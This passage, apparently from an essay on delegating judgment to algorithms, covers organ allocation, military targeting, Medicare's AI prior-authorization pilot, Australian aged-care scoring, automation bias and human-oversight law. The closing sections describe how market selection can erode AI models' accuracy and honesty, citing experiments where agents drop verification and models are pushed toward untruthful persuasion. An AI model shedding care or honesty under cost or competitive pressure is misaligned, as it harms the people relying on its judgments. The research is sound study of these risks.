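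The rise from zero to six is almost no evidence of how fast automation is growing. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison system has scored prisoners with COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department was already using a fraud detection system when it paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas 2020 and New Year. Each agency decides whether its systems count as high-risk, and six agencies that first reported such systems later withdrew those reports, so the true number could well be higher than six.

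The list is more useful as evidence of whom the state judges by machine. Three of the systems assess prisoners and people on parole, two look for cheating by students, and one flags possible fraud by unemployment claimants. All of these people depend on the agency that judges them, as the cost forecast would predict. The law's definition also covers credit, housing and health care, so the definition does not explain why nobody more powerful appears on the list.

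The agencies' stated reasons were also mostly about cost and consistency. The prison system wrote that scoring criminal records by hand would be "labor intensive", and the state university called human supervision of remote exams "cost-prohibitive". The prison system also wanted to rely less on "gut feelings", in response to the old complaint that parole staff were arbitrary. No agency mentioned avoiding blame, but we wouldn't expect an agency to admit to that motive.

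The eighth system was a customized version of ChatGPT that one university campus tried out in spring 2025 to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The campus discontinued it that October, and the inventory gives no reason. This case shows that an institution may stop delegating a judgment to a machine even when that judgment has a high cost score.

Similar systems elsewhere affect many more people. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites an estimate that AI affects decisions about tens of millions of low-income Americans, including on food aid and disability payments. The estimate comes from TechTonic Justice, a campaign group founded by Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who challenged the Arkansas formula. The estimate fits the cost forecast, but a group that represents poor people would naturally look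 for AI in the programs they use.

### Organ allocation: few cases and many scores

Software has more influence over who gets a liver than over who gets parole, even though a mistake in choosing the recipient can kill. Fewer than 1,000 people a year in the UK receive a liver from someone who has died, so no hospital could save much money by automating the choice.

Until 2018, the national transplant service offered most livers to a hospital, whose doctors chose among their own patients. Since then a computer has ranked patients across the country for most livers from donors who died of brain death. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to calculate a transplant benefit score:

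benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without it

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver. The surgeon can decline the liver if it is unsuitable for that patient but cannot simply give it to another patient.

The technical-sounding choice to count only five years has a large effect on younger patients. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a gain of 1.2 years. A 62-year-old would live for two years without it and 4.2 with it, a gain of 2.2 years, and so gets the liver. But if the transplant would extend the younger patient's whole remaining life from five years to 38, and the older patient's from 2.5 to 14.5, the gains are 33 and 12 years, and counting them in full would give the liver to the younger patient. Arvind Narayanan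 and colleagues made the same point about the real score in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024). Almost everyone who gets a new liver survives most of the first five years, so the decades a young person could live after that add little to their score. Older patients tend to score higher because they are more likely to die soon without a transplant.

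NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has reported fewer deaths among people waiting for a liver since it began. Forecasts beyond five years would be much less reliable. Looking only five years ahead can also be defended on moral grounds, since counting every future year would send most livers to the young, even when an older person was about to die. Whether to save the person in most danger or the one with most to gain could not be decided from the data, so the designers had to make that choice themselves.

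Distrust explains this case better than cost does. Hospitals compete for the same livers, and each surgeon has a duty to particular patients and therefore a reason to describe them as desperately ill. American doctors could once raise a patient's priority by moving them into intensive care, and the University of Illinois later paid to settle claims that its hospital had done so needlessly. In 2002 the United States switched to a score that initially used three blood tests, which are much harder to exaggerate. A liver score has to satisfy other hospitals, which have the knowledge and the power to insist on a common rule.

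Transplant services publish the factors they use to rank patients, so rivals can check the ranking. A national service also needs to produce the ranking quickly at any hour, because a donated liver lasts only hours outside the body. Doctors' wish to avoid blame for such painful decisions may have contributed, but it doesn't explain the use of a published ranking, since a lottery or a secret committee would also have taken the decision out of their hands.

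### Military targets: grave and early

The American military was using software in decisions about whom to kill before many employers used it to choose staff, though most people would expect machines to influence those decisions last. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners used software to estimate how many civilians an air strike would kill. Commanders needed the defense secretary's approval if the estimate was above 30, a threshold officials had set. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage it collected.

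Maven has since become a much broader system, supplied by the data company Palantir. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That average of about one target every 86 seconds suggests why commanders wanted the software, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people work at once and planners may have prepared some strikes long before.

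One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

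These accounts may be compatible. If the records still described the school as a military site, software could have processed them correctly and put the school on the list. An officer could then have approved it without looking for newer pictures. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the software made an error, passed one on or had little to do with it.

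Targeting is less of an exception to the cost forecast than it first appears. People near a target cannot appeal, and their families can rarely sue, so the military bears only a small share of the consequences of a wrong decision, even an extremely grave one. Volume is also high in wartime, which would raise the cost score from six to seven.

The distrust forecast correctly predicts that targeting would be late to get public, checkable formulas, because secrecy protects the military from most critics. It cannot explain why the military adopted targeting software anyway. The blame forecast predicts early use, and the dispute over Minab has spread responsibility among officers, intelligence staff and two companies. But the military had a strong reason to want speed whether or not anyone wanted protection from blame, so the case does little to show whether avoiding blame or saving time led to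 the software's use.

### Which part of a judgment goes first

The cost explanation also predicts that, within a single judgment, machines will first apply standards, then grant exceptions, and only later set thresholds and goals. Organizations apply standards millions of times, grant exceptions less often, and may set a threshold only once in several years. Having a machine set the threshold would therefore save almost nothing, and managers would lose some of their power.

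Content moderation has mostly followed this order. In 2021 TikTok said it was starting to use automation only where it was most reliable, according to *Tiktok automated moderation video removal nudity minor safety*, a copy of another Verge article. Meta says people will still make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. In California, parole agents can override the recommended response to a violation if they name the factors that justify doing so.

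Exceptions can disappear even when people are still involved in a decision. California's prison staff cannot change an automated risk score. A prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The county can correct a conviction recorded in error, but it cannot consider whether an accurate record is misleading. A score of five, the highest, bars the prisoner from a program that lets people finish their sentences in the community.

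Language models make the predicted order less reliable, because they can apply a standard that nobody has defined precisely. California's cannabis regulator is developing a tool in which an OpenAI model judges from a photograph whether a package might be "attractive to children". The prompt quotes the regulator's own regulations, but someone still has to decide how cheerful a cartoon can be before it breaks them. The regulator tested the tool on hundreds of images and found its answers very similar to those of staff inspectors. This kind of check treats past decisions as correct. If the tool is stricter or more lenient than inspectors about a new kind of package, it will in effect change the regulator's threshold without anyone having decided to change it.

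Designers can also settle the deeper layers before anyone applies a rule. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems against human trafficking. They argue that choosing which data can stand for trafficking is both a factual and an ethical decision, though developers often treat it as technical. Some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Designers who rely on these features are deciding how much surveillance of people who are not victims to accept for a chance of finding victims, and the organization that uses the system may never discuss that decision.

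A plan at Meta comes closest to contradicting the predicted order. For years, people there reviewed almost every new feature for risks such as harm to children, loss of privacy or the spread of misleading content. WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that the company intended to have AI do much of this work. Such a review affects all the product's users, and it may require weighing one harm against another. But if Meta's managers decided in advance which risks were acceptable, the AI would only be applying their standard, many times a year.

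The layers forecast would fail if organizations in several fields let machines choose thresholds or goals while people went on applying the rules. So far, the cases that don't fit the forecast look different. The officials who asked ChatGPT about humanities grants handed over the standard, the exceptions and most of the threshold in a single question, so there was no order to observe. If that becomes the usual way to delegate, the forecast will describe how organizations automated judgment when they had to write the software themselves, but it will be a poor guide to how they delegate by prompt.

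## AI review of medical claims and care needs

Doctors who treat people on traditional Medicare can usually give a back injection first and send the bill afterwards. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to either ask for approval in advance for 13 kinds of service or have the bill reviewed before Medicare pays it. CMS plans to run this pilot program, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), through 2031. CMS kept its coverage criteria and hired six technology companies to apply them with the help of AI. Applying a settled standard is usually the first part of a judgment that organizations delegate. But CMS requires a clinician to make every refusal, so how much judgment it has delegated depends on what those clinicians do.

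### One request in Ohio

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a 72-year-old woman a second steroid injection for pain that runs down her leg. The doctor sends a request to Innovaccer, which reviews requests from Ohio. According to CMS, the request must identify the patient, the doctor and the clinic, give codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and state how many units the doctor plans within 120 days. The doctor also attaches visit notes, scans, her treatment history and an explanation of why she needs the injection. The notes should include her earlier pain scores, because the checklist for a repeat injection includes how much the last one helped.

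Innovaccer has three days to answer a request, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. Its software helps compare the file with Medicare's criteria. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Cohen (2026) writes that outsiders know little about how any of the companies' systems do this. CMS wants requests approved automatically wherever possible. The company can refuse a request only after a clinician with relevant expertise reviews it and confirms that it does not meet the criteria.

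After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician each time. She can also give the injection anyway, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. The right to appeal applies only to denied claims, so the patient has to have the treatment and risk the bill before appealing.

CMS reimburses the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the fee for a refusal starts from the average regional cost of the service. CMS then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for quality. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that EFF's lawsuit puts the company's share at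 up to 20%. At that rate, and ignoring the discount, a company could earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 injection if the refusal stands, but nothing for approving it.

CMS says the quality adjustment discourages wrongful refusals, but EFF found in a CMS guide that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $1 million from 5,000 refusals that stand, at $200 each. If it becomes careless and gets the worst quality score, its pay falls by 10% to $180 per refusal, and it can make up the loss with 556 more refusals, an increase of about 11%.

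CMS has other penalties. A company earns nothing for a refusal that is reversed when the doctor resubmits or the patient appeals, and it must pay to process every resubmission. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the program if audits find too many errors. But the first two penalties apply only if the doctor resubmits or the patient appeals. If neither does, the company earns the same fee whether the refusal was right or wrong, unless an audit finds the error.

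### The first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the program and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) released more than 800 further pages in October. EFF found that two of the companies had together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, refused more requests than it approved.

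A high refusal rate could mean that many of the requested services were wasteful, that the companies were too strict, or that doctors had not yet learned which documents to attach. EFF's complaint compared approval rates in Texas unfavorably with those of private Medicare Advantage plans, which approve about 92% of requests. But those plans review all sorts of care, whereas CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected that many of them were wasteful.

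*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" and about blank or incomplete decision letters. A doctor who receives a blank letter cannot tell whether to send a missing scan or give up, which makes the right to resubmit much less useful.

The evidence of delay is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical reviews. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks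 now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. An Ohio provider described three patients with spinal fractures crying because they had heard nothing.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it had not fully tested its software and would approve every request automatically until it had. It had little choice, because CMS would not delay the launch and forbids automatic refusals. The plan would in effect set Ohio's threshold at zero to meet a launch date. Doctors in Ohio were still complaining in March about waiting more than a month for an answer, so either the company did not follow the plan for long or requests got stuck before they could be approved.

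### CMS's case for the program

CMS has a reasonable argument that refusals can help patients. It left out emergency care and chose services with published criteria and a record of fraud, waste or possible harm, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. The BMJ panel that recommended against steroid injections would presumably support giving fewer of them. Doctors who get approval also know in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly, and CMS plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the criteria.

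The warning letters also count in the agency's favor, since it noticed many of the problems within weeks and demanded corrections. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The argument would weaken if the program grew. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, and a delay of several weeks would do far more harm for those services.

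Congress has not settled whether WISeR should continue. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. A Republican-led House committee voted in June to bar spending on the program. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a Democratic resolution to repeal it. A temporary spending law that expires on December 11 has kept the program going.

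CMS responds to the fear that machines will make refusals mainly by saying that a licensed clinician makes every refusal. CMS could make this more convincing by publishing how long those clinicians spend on each file and how often they disagree with the software.

### Aged care in Australia

Australia's government has taken away human reviewers' power to overrule an algorithm in its Support at Home program, which began in November 2025 and pays for care that helps older people stay in their homes. An assessor visits or phones the person and fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*, the questionnaire has 13 sections on matters such as health, social support and the home, and draws on 11 established health assessments. One algorithm then uses the answers to set the person's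 level of funding, and another sets their priority. Both follow fixed rules rather than using a language model, and ANAO, the national audit office, calls the funding method a "rules-based algorithm".

Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reports that the questionnaire has 622 questions and that, according to the aged-care researcher Kathy Eagar, only about a fifth of them affect the funding. Assessors can also write notes, but the algorithm does not use them. An assessor might note, for example, that a man's wife does all his lifting and is about to have an operation. That note could shape his care plan, but it would not raise his funding unless one of the scored questions also covered it.

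A second official, the assessment delegate, then reviews the case and can send the finished assessment back once for corrections, but cannot replace the algorithm's result. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, a department official replied that the delegate's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The human therefore checks the facts, while the software makes the value judgment about how much care the person should get.

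Assessors had the power to override during a trial in 2022, but ministers deliberately removed it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Officials defended the change to the Senate with figures from the old system, in which people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved the highest level of funding in about 20% to 25% of cases nationally, but in as many as 60% in some areas. Differences in need are unlikely to explain all of that gap. The officials also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion of unspent funds.

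But consistent results can still be inaccurate. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that each of the 11 health assessments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the assessments. It adds that no study has tested how well the results predict the services people later use. About a quarter of the assessments take place by phone, so the assessor cannot see how someone gets out of a chair.

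By November, 834 people had formally challenged their result, nearly five times the previous year's rate. Officials changed the decision in 24 (13%) of the first 181 reviews they completed. The unchanged decisions are weak evidence that the algorithm was right in those cases. If a reviewer can only correct the answers and run the algorithm again, someone whose answers were accurate but misleading will get the same result.

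In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for plain explanations and public access to the rules, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks earlier, but it was still unclear whether outside experts could reproduce the algorithm's results. The Ombudsman did not test how often those results were clinically wrong.

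He recommended a law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances and has commissioned an independent review that should report in the first half of that year. In late November a Senate committee went further and called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Yesil, a doctor, adds that an override would not fix the scoring.

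The government is right to worry about a return to the old variation, but it can prevent that without banning all overrides. The US parole board let examiners depart from its grid if they gave reasons and a colleague agreed. Australia could adopt a similar rule and also publish how often each region's assessors override the algorithm and in which direction. If the overrides clustered in a few kinds of case, the department would learn which questions the algorithm was missing.

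### How often reviewers disagree with a machine

An American clinician has the power that the Australian delegate lacks, but experiments suggest that people with this power often do not use it when they should. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI, and they deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46% of the time.

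Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in another paper titled *Automation Bias*, had British family doctors choose prescriptions for written cases, then see a computer's advice and choose again. After seeing the advice, the doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5%, so they did better overall with the computer than without it.

People may defer to machines no more than they defer to other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with more than 1,300 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring for a program like WISeR, because clinicians can also follow a colleague's careless advice without checking it.

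The best evidence that human review can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the system should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account, could look up the family's records themselves, and were free to disagree with the score.

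None of these studies involved reviewers whose employer earned a fee when they agreed with the machine. Two American insurers better illustrate how commercial pressure can affect human sign-off. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system that compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures. If the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

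At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 150 doctors for those two months. Cigna answered that the system handled common, inexpensive claims and that the review came after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Review after treatment does not delay care, but no doctor can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, and patients still had to pay the bills.

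The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in a rehabilitation facility. Managers told staff to keep actual stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%, or about five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and that doctors made the coverage decisions. Even so, the risk of punishment gave employees a strong reason not to object when they thought a patient needed a longer stay.

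### What makes a review real

Reviewers need enough time to read the file. CMS sets a deadline for each request but has not guaranteed clinicians a minimum time to review it. The companies have good reason to keep reviews short, because they pay for the clinicians' time. A fixed minimum would waste effort on simple cases, so it would be better to publish the distribution of review times. If the typical refusal took a few seconds, the review would clearly be a formality.

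Human reviewers also need information that the machine lacked or may have misread. If a clinician sees only a summary written by the software, with "criteria not met" at the top, she can check little beyond whether it is consistent. The hotline staff had the caller's story and the family's records. A clinician reviewing a back injection would similarly need the original notes and a phone call to the treating doctor. WISeR offers that call only when a doctor resubmits a refused request, so the first clinician usually signs without one. A clinician who reads the notes and forms an opinion before seeing the recommendation is also less likely to look only for reasons to agree with it.

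A reviewer has authority when their answer takes effect. WISeR's clinicians formally have this authority, but Australia's delegates do not. Authority also affects how carefully people investigate, as Athey, Bryan and Gans argued about employees whose findings no longer matter. An assessor who knows that her notes won't change the algorithm's result has less reason to ask another question.

Finally, reviewers must not be worse off for disagreeing with the machine than for agreeing with it. A WISeR clinician who turns a refusal into an approval may cost her employer up to a fifth of the price of the procedure. CMS could remove this conflict by paying a flat fee for each review, though companies would then have less reason to look for waste. It could also pay the clinicians separately. Fear of blame also pushes reviewers to agree with the machine, although those who do may still be blamed for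 its errors, a position known as the "moral crumple zone". The president of the Australian and New Zealand college of psychiatrists told Weisenberger that clinicians should not be responsible for risks from systems they have limited control over.

An agency can test this directly by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto the scans of real bags. If a company's clinicians caught only one in five planted errors, as the least experienced radiologists did, CMS would know that their approval provided little assurance. This test works for errors of fact, such as a pain score that the software overlooked, but not for value judgments with no agreed right answer.

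### What the law requires

Most laws on sign-off require only that a person take part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts that require such a decision, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

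The word "solely" seems to let an organization escape the rule by adding a person's signature. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidance, which requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An Australian delegate would not meet that standard because she cannot change the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rules on automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA replied that it only advised lenders, who made their own decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would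 have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it because it had not calculated it.

The ruling matters well beyond credit because the court considered how much influence the machine has, not only who signs the decision. If clinicians almost always refused claims when the software recommended refusal, a European court might treat the recommendation as the decision. But the court did not say how strong the influence has to be, and a patient who receives one refusal cannot see how often reviewers followed the software in thousands of other cases. The ruling would be much easier to enforce if organizations had to publish how often their staff decide against the software's recommendation.

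Several American states regulate insurers' refusals of care more directly. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in reviews but allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The decision must rest on the patient's own history and circumstances, not only on data about a group. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Maryland and Nebraska forbid refusals based solely on an algorithm, and Arizona requires medical directors to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

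Arizona's wording is the best of these because it describes how the reviewer should think as well as who she must be. But it sets no minimum review time and does not protect a director who approves more than her employer would like. These laws also regulate only private insurers, not traditional Medicare. State law guarantees an Arizona patient independent judgment if a private insurer refuses her injection, but she has to rely on CMS's own rules if the WISeR company refuses it.

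Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and thinks most of them make matters worse. He argues that people usually cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. He would require an agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it. This test is stricter than any in the state laws, and an agency could meet it by using the planted errors described above.

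The EU's AI Act comes closer to Green's view. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to rely too much on the output, and override or stop the systems. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

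Even then, the Act will not cover every system of this kind. Its list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities about eligibility for benefits and health services. For private health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims review. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European copy of the Australian algorithm might not count as AI. It would still have to comply with Article 22, which covers any automated processing of personal data.

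## How markets select among AI models with different values

The laws on human review govern how people check a machine's decisions, but organizations can still choose which machine to use and replace it when the contract ends. Because models differ in their priorities, these choices can shift which values are in use even when no model changes. Biologists have a precise theory of how this kind of selection works in plants and animals, and researchers have begun to test it on AI.

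### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more copies than others. None requires genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI will meet all three. The conditions apply to both models and prompts, the written instructions a model is given for a job.

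| Condition | Models | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Different models and versions treat the same case differently | Teams write different instructions for the same model |
| Inheritance | Developers build new versions from older ones | Staff copy and edit a prompt that worked |
| Unequal copying | Buyers expand some contracts and end others | Some prompts spread to other teams and others fall out of use |

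Even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier models, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Google's Chrome won so many users from Internet Explorer that Microsoft eventually built its own replacement browser on the same technology as Chrome.

Selection pressure is any process that keeps and copies some variants more than others because of their traits. It can act on AI models even if the models have no desire to be copied and buyers don't know which trait they are favoring.

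### How an average can fall when nobody changes

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, measures how far selection moves the average of a trait in one round:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is the amount of the trait a variant has, and w is its number of copies in the next round per current copy. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative when variants with more of the trait get copied less. The equation works for learning and culture as well as genetics, as *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out.

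Suppose insurers use three equally common models to review claim denials before sending them. The models differ in how often they question a mistaken denial. The insurers compare them only on cost, and a model that questions more mistaken denials costs more because it reads more of each file and sends more cases back to staff.

| Wrongful denials questioned (z) | Cost per claim | Contracts next year for each one now (w) | Share of contracts next year |
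|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3 | 1 | 22% |
| 50% | $2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10% | $1 | 2 | 44% |

The average z is 50% and the average w is 1.5. The covariance is the average product of each model's distances from those two averages:

Cov(w, z) = [(0.4 × −0.5) + (0 × 0) + (−0.4 × 0.5)] / 3 = −0.133

Dividing by 1.5 gives a change of −0.089, so the average falls from 50% to about 41% in one round. If the same renewal rates continue, it falls to about 19% after five rounds, even though no buyer asked for a model that overlooks mistakes. The most careful model kept all its contracts, but its market share fell because the cheaper models grew faster.

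This formula covers only selection. *Price's equation made clear* divides evolutionary change into selection and transmission, and transmission includes any change in the variants themselves between rounds. If all three vendors retrained their models to question wrongful denials ten percentage points more often, the average after one round would be 51% instead of 41%. Developers who care about a trait can therefore offset buyers' selection against it, but they have to keep doing so for as long as that selection continues.

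### Twenty agents in a market for arithmetic

In that example, a model's cost and its willingness to question refusals are linked by assumption. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether selection for one trait can change another that nobody pays for. They set up a population of 20 AI agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

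Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer and could write as much as they liked. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the experimenters replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model rewrote the prompts, with instructions only to introduce variation. Neither the agents nor the rewriter knew what the market rewarded, and the agents never learned how they had done.

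Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. This showed what repeated rewriting did to the prompts without selection. They ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
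| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent with average accuracy lost about 215 units a round in the market with fines, and one that wrote an average amount lost about 209 in the market with token charges, so either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. But the two markets favored very different agents. Prompts in the market with fines came to include lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market with token charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

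The fall in accuracy in the market with token charges is stronger evidence of selection than the rise in the market with fines. Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, though not significantly in the statistical sense, so the model may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. That tendency could explain some of the rise in the market with fines. It would also have pushed accuracy up in the market with token charges, but accuracy there fell sharply.

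### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell because a language model does long multiplication much as a person does, by writing out the steps, and an agent that writes less skips some of them. Among the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral version, so the link came from the model rather than the market. Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait, meaning one that changes under selection because it is linked to the trait buyers reward.

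The Price equation shows why the link is enough. In the insurance example, the renewal rates fit a simple rule, w = 2.5 − 0.5 × cost. The rule doesn't mention wrongful denials, but it implies that

Cov(w, z) = −0.5 × Cov(cost, z)

Selecting cheaper models reduces any trait that makes a model more expensive. If the trait did not affect cost, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 50%, however aggressively insurers cut costs.

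This effect is easy to see in an arithmetic task but unlikely to matter there in practice, because buyers can check the answers with a calculator and would stop paying an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greater where buyers cannot or do not check the work. That includes many value judgments, which have no agreed right answer to check against.

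The experiment also leaves out much of a real market. It used one model, with extended reasoning switched off, and each market selected for only one trait, whereas most buyers care about both cost and quality. The result shows that selection can erode a trait that nobody meant to give up. But accuracy is not a value, and it would take evidence from real purchases and training to tell whether candor or concern for patients is enough of a competitive disadvantage to be eroded too.

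### Training for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competition affects one value, honesty. Two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose the one they preferred.

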